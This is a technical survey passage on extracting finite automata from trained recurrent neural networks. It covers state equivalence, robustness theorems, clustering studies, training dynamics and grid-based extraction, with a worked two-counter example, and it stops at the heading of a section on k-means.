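# Extracting finite automata from recurrent neural networks and testing whether they decompose

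## Recurrent networks, finite automata and the question of independent parts

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and earlier symbols can affect later outputs only through that vector. A finite automaton also reads a sequence symbol by symbol, but it has only finitely many states, and a table lists which state follows which. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have tried to turn trained RNNs into automata that behave the same way, a process usually called extraction.

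The main reason to extract an automaton is that it is easier to understand than the network. A person can read a table of six states, but would struggle to interpret a hundred real numbers that change at every step. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, list among the uses explaining a model's decisions, debugging its errors, and testing theories of syntax against a grammar induced from real sentences. They also compare automata extracted at different points in training to see how a network's strategy changes.

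The states of an extracted automaton may have no further structure, or each may be a combination of the states of simpler parts, just as each of the four settings of a pair of light switches combines the positions of the two switches. Algebra from the 1960s can be used to tell which is the case.

### The network and the automaton side by side

Write x(t) for the symbol that arrives at step t and h(t) for the hidden state after the network has read it. The network starts from a fixed vector h(0) and updates by

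h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)).

A second function g computes the output from the hidden state: y(t) = g(h(t)). In most extraction work, y(t) is yes or no, and the network accepts a string if the output after the string's last symbol is yes.

The same f applies at every step, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. In the simplest version, the Elman network of 1990,

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + V x(t) + b),

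where x(t) is now a vector that stands for the symbol, W and V are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Two later designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), use a more elaborate f with learned gates. According to Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, they are easier to train and cope better with dependencies between distant symbols. The two equations for h(t) and y(t) cover all of these designs.

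For the automaton, the definition in Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), is still close to the one in use. They picture a black box that takes any finite string and answers "yes" or "no". Its workings reduce to a finite set of states Q, a start state q(0), a transition function δ and a set F of accepting states. On each symbol the machine moves by

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), x(t)),

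and it accepts the string if the state after the last symbol is in F. Because δ gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, this is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). The strings that a DFA accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts it.

*Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) shows in diagrams how the two formalisms match: h(t) corresponds to q(t), h(0) to the start state, f to δ, and the classifier g to the set F. Weiss and colleagues point out that a network with yes-or-no outputs is already a deterministic automaton, though possibly one with infinitely many states. Its hidden state is a point in a continuous space, and it may never visit exactly the same point twice. Extracting a finite automaton therefore requires deciding which hidden states to treat as the same state.

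### When two histories count as the same state

Whether two input histories need different states depends only on the language being recognized, so it can be defined without reference to hidden vectors. Two histories u and v are equivalent for a language L if, for every string z, uz is in L exactly when vz is in L. Since z can be empty, equivalent histories must themselves get the same answer. If some z makes the answers differ, z is a distinguishing continuation, and a correct machine must be in different states after u and after v. If no such z exists, the machine does not need to distinguish them.

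In the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, the histories b and aab are equivalent, since both contain an even number of a's and an odd number of b's. Any continuation therefore puts both in the language or neither. The histories a and b are not equivalent, because appending an a to each gives aa, which is in the language, and ba, which is not. This equivalence divides all histories into four classes, one for each combination of the two parities.

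Rabin and Scott present a theorem, which they credit to the logician Anil Nerode, that a finite automaton for L exists exactly when the number of classes is finite. No finite automaton exists for the language of some a's followed by equally many b's. The histories a, aa, aaa and so on each need a different number of b's to finish, so no two are equivalent and the number of classes is infinite.

The classes also give the smallest possible automaton that accepts L. If two histories lead such an automaton to the same state, it runs identically from there on, so no continuation can separate them. Histories from different classes therefore need different states, and the automaton has at least as many states as there are classes. Using the classes themselves as states gives an automaton with exactly that many, called the minimal automaton of L. It starts in the class of the empty string, moves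 from the class of u to the class of us when it reads the symbol s, and accepts in the classes whose members belong to L. The transitions are well defined because adding the same symbol to two equivalent histories keeps them equivalent. Any other automaton of that size that accepts L must also have one state per class, which fixes all its transitions, so it can differ only in the names of its states.

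The minimal automaton depends only on the language a network accepts, so two networks that accept the same strings have the same minimal automaton, even if their weights and the arrangement of their hidden vectors differ. A property of the minimal automaton is therefore primarily a property of the network's behaviour, and showing that the network's internal structure matches the automaton requires separate evidence.

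### The Tomita languages

Most extraction methods have their first trial on seven small regular languages over two symbols, which Tomita published in 1982. The fourth Tomita language contains every string without three a's in a row. The fifth is the language of two even counts used above. (Some papers write 0 and 1 for the symbols instead of a and b.)

These languages are convenient because their minimal automata are known. Researchers can train a network on examples from one of the languages, extract an automaton, minimise it, and compare it with the known one, state for state. The minimal automata are also tiny. Merrill and Tsilivis give them between one and four states, while Weiss and colleagues put the largest at five. Both counts are correct, because only Weiss and colleagues include the "sink", a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves. In the fourth language, every string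 that contains three a's in a row leads to this state, since nothing added afterwards can make the string acceptable.

Success on machines of this size is weak evidence that a method will work on larger ones. Weiss and colleagues therefore moved on to randomly generated automata, but even these had at most ten states and ten symbols.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) separates two aims of extraction. One is to approximate the trained network, and the other is to recover the target automaton, which defines the task the network was trained on. Fidelity measures success at the first aim and is the share of test strings on which the extracted automaton and the network give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Accuracy measures success at the second and is the share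 of test strings on which a model gives the correct label.

Equal accuracy does not show that two models work alike. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test strings correctly. An automaton that reproduces all of the network's labels, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. The true automaton for the task has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. An automaton that mislabels only ten strings, all of which the network labels correctly, has the same accuracy as the network, but its fidelity is 80% because the two disagree on twenty strings.

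Accuracy and fidelity also differ in practice. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) reports accuracies from 70% to nearly 90% for its extracted models, and fidelities from 82% to over 95%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* that fidelity is trivially 100% when the network and the automaton are both perfect on the test set. To get a more realistic comparison, they flipped the labels of four training strings, trained several kinds of network on the altered data and extracted an automaton from each. Most fidelities stayed close to 100%. The exception was a variant that multiplies its input and hidden-state terms together. On the seventh Tomita language, that network still labelled about 99% of strings correctly, but the automaton extracted from it agreed with it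 on only 40%. This was a single trial, and fidelity improved when they allowed more states at the start of the extraction, so the mismatch was at least partly due to the extraction.

In the opposite case, an automaton faithfully copies a faulty network, which can expose the network's errors. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction procedure quickly found strings that the network misclassified, including "25.net", which has no @ sign. The earlier version of their work, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), reports a 118-state automaton that agreed with a network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings. That network also had perfect scores but accepted a word outside its target language. An automaton chosen for accuracy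 would have hidden the flaw. Fidelity is therefore the right measure for studying what a network has learned, although it covers only the strings tested.

### Two counters in six states

A small artificial example, called here the two-counter machine, illustrates the question of independent parts. It reads the symbols a and b, and each of its states is a pair (i, j), where i is 0 or 1 and j is 0, 1 or 2. The symbol a flips i and leaves j unchanged. The symbol b adds one to j modulo 3 and leaves i unchanged. The machine starts in (0, 0), so i records whether the number of a's read is odd, and j records the number of b's modulo 3. The only accepting state is (0, 0).

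All six states are necessary. For any state (i, j), some string of a's and b's leads from it to (0, 0) and from every other state to somewhere else, so that string distinguishes (i, j) from the rest. If the machine instead accepted whenever i was 0, j would never affect acceptance, and the minimal automaton would have only two states.

An observer who extracts this automaton from a network does not get the pairs. The states come out in no particular order and with arbitrary names, perhaps like this:

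| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| P (start, accepting) | S | R |
| Q | T | S |
| R | U | T |
| S | P | U |
| T | Q | P |
| U | R | Q |

Could an observer who sees only these six unlabelled states discover that two separate counters are running?

Here, "separate" means that the next values of i and j each depend only on their own current value and the symbol. Two smaller machines, one with two states and one with three, could therefore read the same input without exchanging information, and their joint state would be the state of the large machine. A slight change in the rules would prevent this. If b advanced j only when i was 0, the three-state machine would need the two-state machine's current state each time it read b.

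The natural way to search for the counters is to sort the states into groups. A partition puts each state in exactly one group, called a block. Sorting by i puts P, R and T in one block and Q, S and U in the other. Sorting by j gives three blocks of two: P with S, R with U, and Q with T. There are 203 ways to partition six states, and the names in the table don't show which two correspond to the counters. Finding them requires using the arrows to check whether, for each input, all the states in a block move to the same block. A partition with this property is called closed.

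The fifth Tomita language is one such case. Its automaton combines two parities in four states, few enough for a person to spot the structure by eye. But when parts are combined, their state counts multiply. Ten parities, each with its own symbol, make an automaton of 1,024 states whose transition table has 10,240 entries, while ten separate two-state machines need only 200 entries in total.

Independent parts matter for interpretability because a part that updates by itself can be studied by itself, and what someone learns about it remains true whatever the other parts are doing. If a network built on the two counters began to misclassify strings with many b's, and its hidden state divided as the automaton does, a researcher could ignore the a's and look for the fault in the three-state counter for b's.

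## Whether hidden states behave like automaton states: proofs and measurements

Two counters in an extracted automaton are evidence about the network's internals only if the hidden vectors fall into groups that behave like the automaton's states. All the vectors in a group must lead to the same answers on every continuation, and each input symbol must carry the whole group into a single group. Proofs can establish conditions under which every network must work this way. Researchers can also measure how often this happens in practice, using trained networks for which they already know the correct automaton.

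### What noise forces on a network

If a network accepts exactly the strings of a regular language, its hidden vectors can be grouped into automaton states. Two vectors are equivalent, as two histories are, when the same continuations lead to acceptance from both. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues treated such a network as a machine with uncountably many states and merged the equivalent ones, which gives the minimal automaton.

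This doesn't guarantee anything about where the vectors lie. The vectors that correspond to one automaton state could be so finely mixed with those of another that no boundary could separate them. Tiňo and colleagues show how this can happen. For each input string, the vectors from which the network answers correctly form an open set, so a small enough change to any of them leaves the answer the same. But a vector is equivalent to a given automaton state only if the network answers correctly from it on every string, and there are infinitely many strings. The change that a vector can tolerate may shrink towards zero as the strings get longer, so an arbitrarily small disturbance could make the network fail on some long string.

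Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, ruled out this possibility by assuming noise. He proved that a network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. A textbook section, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, states the result more exactly. If the computation is robust, the state space contains one region for each automaton state. The regions do not overlap, and each includes its boundary and contains at least a small ball, so it cannot be dust. A region can consist of all the points from which the network gives the same output as the automaton does from the corresponding state.

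Casey assumed bounded noise, which is usually justified by the rounding errors that every digital computer makes. As Tiňo and colleagues describe his setting, the hidden state may follow any path that strays from the exact one by less than some small distance, and the network must still end in the correct region, accept or reject. Casey also assumed that both regions are closed, meaning that they contain their boundaries.

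A rough argument, simpler than Casey's proof, shows why noise has this effect. Suppose that each coordinate of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, and that at every step noise can shift each coordinate by up to ε. After reading a history u, the network could be anywhere in a small cube with sides of length 2ε, and every point in that cube must lead to correct answers from then on. If v is a history that is not equivalent to u, some continuation requires different answers after the two, so their cubes cannot share a point. Only finitely many separate cubes of this size fit into a bounded space. With d coordinates, the number is at most

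(1 + 1/ε)^d.

With noise, the language therefore has finitely many classes of histories, so it is regular by Nerode's theorem. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 121 states with two coordinates and 11^100 states, a number with more than a hundred digits, with 100 coordinates.

Casey's article likewise includes a corollary that networks with noise in their state variables can perform only finite-state computations. The published proof was technically incorrect because it relied on a more general theorem than the one he had stated. Casey (1998) stated the more general theorem and repaired the proof in *Correction to Proof*.

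The theory also predicts how the hidden state moves. If the automaton has a loop, a state it stays in while it keeps reading the same symbol, then that symbol must map the corresponding region into itself. Casey proved that the network must have an attractor there, a set towards which nearby points converge. Tiňo and colleagues looked for such attractors in small trained networks with two or three state units, and found a single attracting point for every loop they examined. When the automaton had a cycle of five states on one symbol, the hidden state settled into an orbit that visited five points in turn. A noise-resistant network for the two-counter machine would presumably settle into orbits of three points if it read only b's.

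### Kolen's objection

A few years before Casey's theorem, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that extracted finite automata can be illusions, because nearby hidden states can have very different futures and the extracted machine can depend on how the observer divides up the state space.

Kolen's example of diverging futures is a network with three state units and no input, which he specified by an equation rather than trained. The output is A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started the network from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step all the points gave output B, and after ten they all gave A. By step 17 some gave A and others B, and by step 50 the points had spread across the network's whole attractor. The largest distance between two points grew exponentially until the size of the attractor limited it.

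An extraction method that treated the original ball as one state would see that state lead sometimes to one successor and sometimes to another, even though the network is deterministic. Using smaller balls delays this split but doesn't prevent it. Kolen added that distinguishing a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many is very difficult and probably intractable.

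To show the observer's influence, Kolen imagined a point moving round a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes down r when the point is in the right half and l when it is in the left half. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. Kolen collected the possible runs from many points with different speeds and treated them as the sentences of a language. A context-free grammar can generate this language, but no finite automaton can recognise it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language is not even context-free. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from the observer.

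Casey's noise assumption is a good answer to the worry about diverging states, at least for networks that satisfy it. If noise of size 0.01 could move Kolen's network anywhere within the starting ball, its output at step 17 would depend on the noise, so it would not be computing anything reliably and the theorem would not apply. In a network that recognises a language under noise, nearby points may still drift apart, even chaotically, but only inside the region of a single automaton state, so the divergence never changes the network's answer.

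The observer also has less influence when the network is a recogniser. Kolen's moving point has no output, so the observer has to supply one, whereas a trained recogniser's yes-or-no output already determines which hidden states are equivalent. An observer who respects this equivalence has no choice in how to group the states. The objection still applies to anyone who groups hidden states by position alone, as most clustering methods do.

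Kolen made an exception for engineering. If someone trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network, its dynamics may not matter. He was criticizing people who want the automaton to explain the network.

### A network that counts without bound

Some networks have no exact finite automaton. For example, a network might have one unit whose value can grow without limit, adding 1 for every a and subtracting 1 for every b, while a few other units check that no a comes after a b. If the network accepts when the count has returned to zero, it recognises the language of some a's followed by equally many b's, which has infinitely many classes of histories.

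A 42-state finite automaton that counts up to 20 and rejects anything longer agrees with this network on every string of up to 41 symbols. The shortest string on which they differ has 21 a's and 21 b's. High fidelity on short strings is therefore no evidence that a network is finite-state.

Noise eventually makes the counter unreliable, because nothing in the update pulls the count back to a whole number. If each step can add an error of 0.01, the count may be off by a half after 50 steps. A unit that stays between 0 and 1 can also count, by halving its value for each a and doubling it for each b, but it runs out of precision much sooner. Its values after ten and eleven a's differ by less than 0.0005. On a real computer such a network has only finitely many states, but an automaton with all of them would be useless as an explanation.

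### Trained networks that never become finite-state

Casey's theorem applies only to robust networks, and training does not always produce one. Omlin and Giles (1996) observed that networks trained to behave like finite automata can perform worse on long strings, which they attributed to instability in how the networks represent the automaton's states. They also proved that a simple algorithm can construct a network whose representations stay stable, so that it classifies strings of any length correctly.

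Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested whether trained networks were finite-state. They trained one network for each of the seven Tomita languages, using Tomita's short lists of example strings. Each network had 17 parameters and only two hidden units, so they could examine its whole state space as a square.

Their test starts by splitting the hidden vectors that the network can reach into accepting and rejecting ones. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. If the process stops, the groups are the states of a deterministic automaton that matches the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the process never stops. A computer can handle only finitely many points, so Blair and Pollack approximated the square with a 200 × 200 grid and then a 500 ×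 500 one. An automaton that stays the same size on the finer grid suggests that the network is finite-state, and one that grows sharply suggests that it is not.

| Tomita language | Automaton size, 200 × 200 grid | Automaton size, 500 × 500 grid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Finite-state |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | Not finite-state after 10,000 epochs |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | Not finite-state after 10,000 epochs |
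| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | Four states after 400 epochs |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | Finite-state |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | Three states after 600 epochs |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | Not finite-state after 10,000 epochs |

The sizes were measured when each network had first learned its training strings. All seven target languages are regular, but three of the networks had found a non-regular way to fit the examples and kept it. The fourth network changed abruptly. At epoch 371 (an epoch is one pass through the training strings), its automaton on the finer grid had as many as 2,564 states. One epoch later, after its weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004, the test produced the correct four-state automaton.

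A network can be finite-state without its states forming visible clusters. The fifth network is finite-state according to the test, but its hidden vectors look like scattered points. Blair and Pollack extracted seven states from it by following where the points go, although the minimal automaton has four.

Blair and Pollack stress that grid calculations are strong empirical evidence and not a proof. They also acknowledge that the result depends on the sparse training data and that fuller training sets might have prevented the networks from learning non-regular solutions.

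### Reading the automaton's state from the hidden vector

Larger networks have too many dimensions for a grid. Researchers can instead run the network and the known minimal automaton on the same strings and check whether they can determine the automaton's state from the hidden vector.

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained a recurrent network on each of about 500 regular languages, which they generated from random regular expressions. The minimal automata had up to 14 states. Each network typically trained on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. To get hard negative examples, they swapped or shuffled the characters of accepted strings until the automaton rejected the result. At every step of every string, they recorded the network's hidden vector and the automaton's current state. They then trained a separate model, called a decoder, to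 predict the state from the vector.

Some of the decoders were linear and could separate states only with flat boundaries. Others allowed curved boundaries, but were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy was "in general not very high" for either kind, and it fell as the automata got larger. A deliberately oversized nonlinear decoder never fit even its training data without error. Michalenko and colleagues concluded that the networks used the same part of the hidden space for more than one automaton state.

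They therefore looked for coarser groupings, which they call superstates. Their procedure tries merging each pair of states, keeps the merger that gives the most accurate decoding, and repeats this until only two groups remain. Decoding always gets easier with fewer groups, and with one group it is always correct, so they compared their mergers with random ones. Theirs reached 90% accuracy with fewer mergers.

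Many of the superstates made intuitive sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the procedure merged two states in which the automaton reads a run of letters from a to d at different points in the address. In a language of dates, it tended to merge states that correspond to the same position in the string.

However, the procedure can merge two states without merging their next states. Suppose it merged only P and Q in the two-counter machine. On reading a, P goes to S and Q goes to T, so the new superstate has two possible successors and cannot be a state of a deterministic machine. Michalenko and colleagues recognise this and describe the merged machines as nondeterministic automata. They say that transitions affect the search only implicitly, through the decoder's training. The superstates therefore need not form a closed partition.

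They did measure transitions separately, with a score they call transitional accuracy. To compute it, they take the decoder's estimate of the original, unmerged state, look up where the automaton would go from there, and check whether the network's next hidden vector falls in the right superstate. In the example, a network that moved from P to S and from Q to T would score perfectly, even though knowing only that it was in the superstate {P, Q} would not be enough to predict where it would go next. High transitional accuracy therefore shows that the network follows the automaton's transitions, but not that the superstates form a smaller automaton with its own transition rules.

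The mergers cannot be exact if the network is accurate. With identical hidden vectors for two states of the minimal automaton, a network would give the same answer for both on the continuation that distinguishes them, and would be wrong for one. The vectors must therefore differ, though perhaps in a way too small or too tangled for a decoder to detect from the available samples.

### Looking for clusters without the answers

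Training a decoder requires the correct automaton states, which a researcher with an unfamiliar network would not have. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether clustering algorithms, which use only the hidden vectors, find groups that match automaton states.

The researchers used 59 regular languages. Five came from earlier work, including the third, fifth and seventh Tomita languages and a model of a messaging server, and the rest came from randomly generated machines with 5 to 12 states. They trained four kinds of network: Elman networks with tanh units, Elman networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit), LSTMs and GRUs. Each network had 50,000 training strings of up to 15 symbols and was trained until it made no errors on the validation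 data for three epochs in a row. They kept the 1,350 of 1,416 trained networks that got at least 80% of a final set of test strings right.

To score a cluster, they looked at the automaton states that its vectors came from. If n_k is the number of vectors in cluster k, and n_qk is the number of those that belong to automaton state q, the cluster's ambiguity is

amb(k) = − Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) log(n_qk / n_k),

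with the number of automaton states as the base of the logarithm. A cluster whose vectors all belong to one state has ambiguity 0, and an even mixture of all the states has ambiguity 1. For the two-counter machine, an even mixture of two of its six states would score about 0.39. The overall score averages the clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering with a score of zero counts as perfect.

A perfect clustering may use several clusters for one automaton state, which is harmless for extraction. Vectors in one cluster may move to two different clusters on the same symbol. If both clusters belong to the same automaton state, an extraction method can pick either as the next state and the resulting automaton will still accept the right strings.

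A linear classifier (logistic regression) separated the states perfectly in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks, or 91%, when trained on the correct state labels. K-means clustering, which divides vectors into k groups around k centres, was perfect in only 49 networks when k equalled the number of automaton states. With eight times as many groups it was perfect in 783, or 58%, although its worst score was still 0.67. Muškardin and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn non-minimal representations, with several clusters of vectors for a single automaton state.

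The most successful algorithm, mean shift, got a perfect score on 1,331 networks at its finest setting. But at that setting it produced 391 clusters on average, and sometimes more than 1,400, for automata with at most 12 states. Putting every vector in its own cluster guarantees a perfect score, and Muškardin and colleagues say that many of these clusterings hardly group anything.

GRUs had the clearest clusters, and Elman networks with ReLU units had the least clear. Muškardin and colleagues suggest this may be because the values of tanh units tend to be near their limits of −1 and 1, while ReLU units have no upper limit. More accurate networks also had less ambiguous clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. As training improved a network's accuracy, its ambiguity usually fell.

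The results differed for 15 context-free languages, which require unbounded memory like the counting network's. Pushdown automata, which are finite automata with an added stack, recognise these languages. Muškardin and colleagues labelled hidden vectors in three ways: by the pushdown automaton's current location alone, by location and stack height, and by location and top stack symbol. All 600 networks were more than 80% accurate, but logistic regression separated the labels perfectly in only 30 to 43 of them, depending on the labelling, and k-means with its largest number of groups did so in 10 to 16. Accuracy and ambiguity were no longer correlated (−0.01).

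A finite set of clusters cannot represent an unlimited count, so some failure was inevitable. Adding stack height to the labels made little difference, which is harder to explain. These networks may store the count in a form that no labelling based on a single pushdown automaton would capture.

### States that merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how automaton states appear in the first place. Their main task was streaming parity, in which a network reads zeros and ones and has to output 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. A two-state automaton solves it. They trained a network with 100 ReLU units on every string of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each epoch. Their extraction treats the hidden vector after each string as a state, and two strings share a state if they lead to the same vector.

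At the start of training, the small random weights gave an automaton with few states and random outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorising the training set. A full tree for strings of up to 10 symbols has 2,047 states. States began to merge just as the training error reached zero. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state and the automaton became finite. At that moment the error fell suddenly for strings of all lengths. The trained network was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the longest training length.

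They attribute the merging to hidden states and outputs changing smoothly. When two histories have nearby hidden vectors and require the same answer, and the network already gets one right, moving the other's vector towards that of the correctly answered history also moves its output towards the right answer. Ordinary training can therefore pull the two vectors together.

To turn this into mathematics, van Rossem and Saxe modelled two nearby vectors and the N continuations that follow them in the training data. Write D for the squared distance between the two vectors. At the end of training it is

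D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

Here B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the correct outputs for the two histories, taken over the continuations. If the correct outputs differ anywhere, B is not zero and the vectors stay apart. If they agree everywhere, B is zero and D equals A, or zero if A is negative. The value of A depends on the start of the interaction:

A = D(0) − c G(0) / D(0),

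where G(0) is the average squared gap between the network's initial outputs for the two histories, and c increases with N and with how quickly the hidden vectors learn relative to the output function. So the vectors merge if they start close together compared with the difference in their outputs.

From this, van Rossem and Saxe derived a rough rule that longer histories merge more easily than short ones, and that merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. Their experiments were consistent with this. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged required the same outputs on every continuation. When they varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Where accuracy stayed at chance, the network had fitted its training strings with a tree of states that it never merged.

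Merging was also incomplete. Short histories often kept their own states, and even some long histories that should have merged did not, perhaps because their vectors never came close. The final automaton had far more than two states, but standard minimisation reduced it to the correct two.

One of their claims is too strong. They argue that if the training data contains every string up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, the learned automaton, once finite, must be equivalent to the task's. But two automata with n and m states can agree on every string shorter than n + m − 2 and still differ on one of that length. A learned automaton with 50 states could match parity on every string of up to 49 symbols and fail at 50. The evidence that these networks learned parity comes from the minimised automaton and the tests on very long strings.

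The same pattern appeared for tasks based on random automata and for tanh units. The model covers only interactions between pairs of vectors that are already close, and it leaves out noise and regularisation. It explains why equivalent states tend to merge, but not which ones will.

### Where proof and measurement agree and clash

The extra clusters and redundant states are consistent with Casey's theorem, which gives each automaton state one region, because a region can consist of several separate clumps as long as the network gives the same answers from all of them. This also explains why k-means did badly with the minimal number of clusters even where a linear classifier did well. K-means groups points that are close together, while the theorem guarantees only that the regions for different states do not overlap.

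The superstates of Michalenko and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theorem. If the hidden vectors for two states of the minimal automaton really overlap, the network cannot be a robust recogniser of the language. The most likely explanation is that many of their networks were not robust recognisers. They trained on about 1,000 strings per language, while Muškardin and colleagues, who used 50,000 and required perfect validation scores, found the states separable in most networks. The two studies used different languages and architectures, so this comparison is not conclusive, but the fall in ambiguity during training also supports this explanation.

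The measurements also cannot fully check Casey's assumption that the network is right on strings of every length and under noise. A network whose vectors cluster perfectly on strings of 15 symbols may still fail on strings of 500, and the clustering does not show how much noise the regions would tolerate. This matters in practice, since three of Blair and Pollack's networks fitted all their training strings without being finite-state.

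Even a network that meets all of Casey's conditions may not have separate parts. For the two-counter machine, the theorem guarantees at least six regions that do not overlap, but it does not determine how they are arranged. The regions for P, R and T, in which the number of a's is even, could lie on one side of the hidden space and the others on the opposite side, or all six could be arranged in no particular order. The minimal automaton would be the same in both cases.

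## Extraction by dividing up the hidden states after training

The oldest way to extract an automaton from an unfamiliar network is to divide up the hidden vectors it produces after training, without changing its weights. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) credits the idea to papers that Giles and colleagues published in 1991 and 1992.

### The common recipe

Most of these methods follow the same five steps:

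1. Run a set of strings through the trained network and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Divide the vectors into groups. Each group is a candidate state, and the group that contains h(0) is the start state.
3. For each group and each symbol, record which groups the network moves to.
4. If a group leads to more than one group on the same symbol, resolve the conflict.
5. Minimise the resulting automaton.

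A group is an accepting state if the network outputs yes for its vectors. When the outputs differ within a group, some methods use the majority output and others use the output for the first vector they found.

Minimisation merges the duplicate states that arise when several groups represent the same automaton state, but it cannot separate two states that were placed in the same group. Most errors therefore come from the grouping and from how a method resolves conflicts.

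### A conflict worked by hand

Suppose that a network with two hidden units has learned the two-counter machine. The first unit is near 0.1 after an even number of a's and near 0.9 after an odd number. The second is near 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 when the number of b's leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by three. Cutting each unit's range in half at 0.5 gives four cells. Two of them contain a single automaton state and two contain a pair:

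| Cell | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| {P} | {S} | {R, T} |
| {S} | {P} | {Q, U} |
| {R, T} | {Q, U} | {R, T} from R, but {P} from T |
| {Q, U} | {R, T} | {Q, U} from U, but {S} from Q |

The network is deterministic, but the cell {R, T} has two successors on b because the grid is too coarse to separate R from T. The network rejects in both states, so its outputs there don't distinguish them.

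The extracted automaton now depends on which arrow the method keeps. If it keeps the arrows from R and U, which the network reaches first, then reading b in {R, T} leads back to {R, T}, and the automaton can never return to P once it has read a b. It accepts only strings with an even number of a's and no b's. It still agrees with the network on about five sixths of long random strings, because the network accepts only about one sixth of them.

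Suppose instead that the method keeps the most frequent arrow. On long random strings the network visits R and T about equally often, so which arrow is kept depends on chance. If the method keeps the arrows from T and Q, every b moves the automaton back and forth between two cells, and it accepts exactly the fifth Tomita language. The automaton still has two independent parts, but one of them is a parity counter that the network does not contain, and a test for independent parts would still detect it.

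Dividing each unit's range into three intervals, with cuts at one third and two thirds, puts the values 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in different intervals. The six states then occupy six of the nine cells, and no cell has conflicting arrows.

### Equal intervals and a breadth-first search

Omlin and Giles (1996) used a grid of this kind in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks were second-order, meaning each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit and an input unit, so each symbol has its own matrix for updating the hidden state. The hidden units take values between 0 and 1, and one of them is also the output. The network accepts a string if that unit ends above 0.5.

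With q intervals for each of N units, the grid has q^N cells. Eight units and ten intervals give a hundred million cells, too many to examine one by one, so the algorithm explores only those it can reach from the initial vector h(0). It starts by applying each symbol to h(0). If the new vector lands in an unvisited cell, that cell becomes a state and the vector becomes its representative. If the cell already has a representative, the algorithm only adds an arrow to it. It repeats this from each new representative, in the order it found them, and stops when every state has an arrow for every symbol. In an example with two units and three intervals, the search visits six of the nine cells. Minimising the resulting automaton gives the one for strings without three 0s in a row.

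This search follows only one vector from each cell, so it never finds a conflict. On the coarse grid for the two-counter machine, it would follow R, skip T and return the automaton that accepts no b's. Because the search always returns a deterministic automaton, getting one is not evidence that the cells match the network's states.

The choice of q therefore matters. Omlin and Giles suggest extracting with q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keeping the first automaton that labels every training string correctly. In their experiments this was always the smallest automaton that did so. They tested the rule on a randomly generated language whose minimal automaton has ten states. For each of five training sets they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units, and from each network they extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. These are the average error rates on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols:

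| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The smallest automaton did best except with 50 training strings, where the difference was not statistically significant. It nearly always outperformed the network, though Omlin and Giles conclude that it always did. With 100 training strings and test strings of up to 15 symbols, its error rate was 38.19% and the network's was 38.09%.

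Their rule selects for accuracy, because it compares each automaton with the training labels and not with the network's outputs. Two classifiers must disagree on a share of strings at least as large as the difference between their error rates. With 300 training strings, the chosen automata and their networks therefore disagreed on at least 13.5% of the long strings on average, which limits fidelity to about 86%. Selecting for accuracy suits the stated purpose of inferring a good grammar, but not explaining the network's errors.

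### K-means and the number of clusters

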